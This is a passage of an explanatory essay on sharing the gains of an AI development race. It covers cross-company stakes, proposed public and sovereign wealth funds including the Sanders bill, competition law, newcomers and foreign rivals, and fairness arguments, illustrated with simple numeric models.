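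Most existing stakes run in one direction. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, owns 27 percent of OpenAI, but OpenAI has no similar stake in Microsoft. Google has likewise invested in Anthropic, one of its main competitors. If one firm in the fast race owned 27 percent of the other, it would reduce its spending from 25 to about 18, while the other would still spend about 25, so total spending would fall from 50 to about 43.

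These stakes probably restrain spending less than the calculation suggests. Large technology companies also sell computing power to the developers they own shares in, so they profit when those developers spend more. Microsoft's share of the reward was also uncertain for many years, because a clause in its contract would have ended its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). The clause appears to have ended in April 2026.

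### Public funds and government stakes

Most recent proposals for dividing the gains from AI would share them with the public rather than among developers. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give people a direct share in AI's growth, and it might donate some of its own stock to start one, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the company and the administration were in early talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other AI companies give up stakes too, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

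Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger, compulsory transfer in June 2026. According to a summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to hand over half of its stock. At valuations then, the fund would have been worth about $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each person in the United States.

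The bill would discourage newcomers more than established companies. An established developer would keep half of its profits and bear half of its future costs, so its rate of return from racing would stay about the same. Investors in a new company would pay all the early costs and then give up half of their stock when sales reached the threshold. If a start-up costs 30 and has an even chance of being worth 100 or nothing, investors can now expect a profit of 20, but under the bill they would expect a loss of 5.

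The fund's votes could matter more than its dividends. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. Its mandate would include public safety, and one member would represent expertise in AI safety. Because the fund would own half of every large developer, it would gain nothing when one took business from another. It could therefore press all of them to follow the same limit on speed.

A voluntary stake could have the opposite effect. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the developers are interested in such a fund partly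 as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

None of these plans had taken effect by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the White House had released no details of its talks as of July, and that companies might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. In June, CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it. In October, Cannon's *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (2026) proposed a milder plan, under which adults would get accounts that give them a stake in technology stocks.

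All of these plans would benefit ordinary shareholders and taxpayers, but not a developer that finished a month behind the winner. They would do little about the race itself, except possibly through the fund's votes.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Developers can agree to share gains most easily when they are evenly matched. Suppose three labs with equal chances of winning compete for a prize of 100. Each expects about 33 whether the winner takes everything or takes 55 and leaves 22.5 for each of the others, so all three benefit if sharing saves research costs or reduces risk.

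If one lab is a year ahead, it has a 55 percent chance of winning in Gan's model, so its expected share of the prize under winner-take-all is 55 percent. The agreement would lower that to about 40 percent and raise each rival's expected share from 22.5 percent to about 30 percent. The leader will refuse unless the savings from a calmer race are worth at least 15 percent of the prize to it or its rivals compensate it. Labs often disagree about who is ahead, which may make agreement easier if each thinks it could lose, but makes it harder if each is confident of winning.

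The winner might also break an early promise to share its gains. A company that controlled the most capable AI might have enough money and political influence to delay payment for years, and in the extreme case might be strong enough to ignore the courts. Developers can reduce this problem by transferring assets, such as shares, before the race ends. Shares that a rival already holds are harder to take back than a promise of future cash, although they too are worth little if no court can enforce the owner's rights.

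### Competition law

Agreements between rivals can break competition law even when their purpose is good. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has similar rules. If two developers share profits, each has less reason to cut prices or improve its products, because it receives part of what its rival earns. Customers could lose more from this than the companies save on research.

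A research agreement can harm the public. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the major American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem. They settled that year by accepting an order that ended the arrangement. An agreement to slow down AI would differ if it delayed a dangerous technology instead of one that made cars cleaner, but a court would have to decide which kind it was delaying.

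Since 1984, American courts have had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. This helps developers that want to do safety research together, but it offers less protection to agreements that divide profits or limit how fast each company works. Developers would face less legal risk if a law required the profit sharing or a regulator supervised it. Officials could then insist that the companies keep competing on price.

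### Newcomers and foreign rivals

A generous loser's share attracts companies that don't intend to win. This is especially easy in AI because a developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. After the winner releases its system, a newcomer could distill it to reach a similar test score at a fraction of the cost, then claim to have finished close behind. The rules would have to require evidence of independent work, such as dated training records, much as an independent invention defence would have to exclude copying.

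The simplest protection is to pay only companies that joined before the race was decided and put something at risk, for instance by contributing shares. This would exclude latecomers, but it could also protect established developers from a better competitor.

Companies outside the agreement create a different problem. Suppose one of the two firms in the fast race must give up 45 if it wins, while its foreign rival may keep the full 100. The first firm cuts its spending from 25 to about 12, and the foreign firm cuts its own only to 23. Total spending drops from 50 to 35, so there is less waste, but the foreign firm is now almost twice as likely to win as the first. A government that sees the race as a matter of national power may consider the foreign firm's advantage worse than the waste.

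Several analysts made a similar objection to the Sanders bill, telling The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they cannot apply to companies that were foreign from the beginning. Other governments are also funding AI development, so they may not want to restrain their own companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, and that Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026.

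### Whether the winner deserves the whole prize

There is also a fairness argument for dividing the gains. In Loury's model, two identical firms do the same research at the same cost, and chance decides which one succeeds first. If the winner receives everything, the difference in their rewards is entirely due to luck. Someone who thinks rewards should depend on effort or contribution could therefore argue for paying both firms about the same.

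The argument for dividing the gains is strongest when developers finish close together. A developer that is two years ahead has probably done something better than its rivals, whereas a lead of a few weeks may come from a training run that happened to go well. Thompson and Kuhn treated the order of patent applications filed within six months of each other as close to random. A similar period for AI, set at roughly the longest lead that luck alone can produce, could help decide which developers count as near-rivals.

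One reply is that the developers chose the gamble. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished bad luck that nobody could have avoided from the outcome of a gamble that a person could have declined. On this view, a developer that knew the rules and hoped to win everything cannot complain when it loses, any more than someone who buys a losing lottery ticket can.

But entering a winner-take-all race shows only that a developer prefers racing to staying out. It may never have had the option of a race with a shared prize. In the fast race, the 55/45 split would raise two firms' joint profit from 48 to 81, so both would choose the smaller gamble if they could. The reply also doesn't cover people outside the companies, who may suffer from a catastrophe without having agreed to any gamble. Their claim is a reason to limit the danger or share the gains with the public, but it doesn't mean the runner-up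 deserves a payment.

Sen. Bernie Sanders has argued separately that the public should share the gains because AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. His office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI "was not created out of thin air". If he is right, the public has a claim even on a developer that won by skill and had no close rival. The argument gives the runner-up no special claim, because the runner-up used the same collective knowledge.

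Defenders of a single large prize also reply that it draws people into risky work they would otherwise avoid. Suppose two firms can each pay 10 for a 5 percent chance of an invention worth 300. If the winner takes everything, each firm can expect to win 14.6 by attempting it, so both do. If a firm instead receives 45 percent of the prize whenever its rival succeeds, even if it has done no research, it can expect 6.75 by doing nothing. An attempt then adds only 7.9, less than the 10 it costs, so neither firm tries.

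This reply is much weaker against sharing only with rivals that also succeed. If both firms try, the chance that both succeed is only 1 in 400, and dividing the prize equally in that case leaves each firm's expected winnings at 14.6. A firm that succeeds alone would still collect the full 300.
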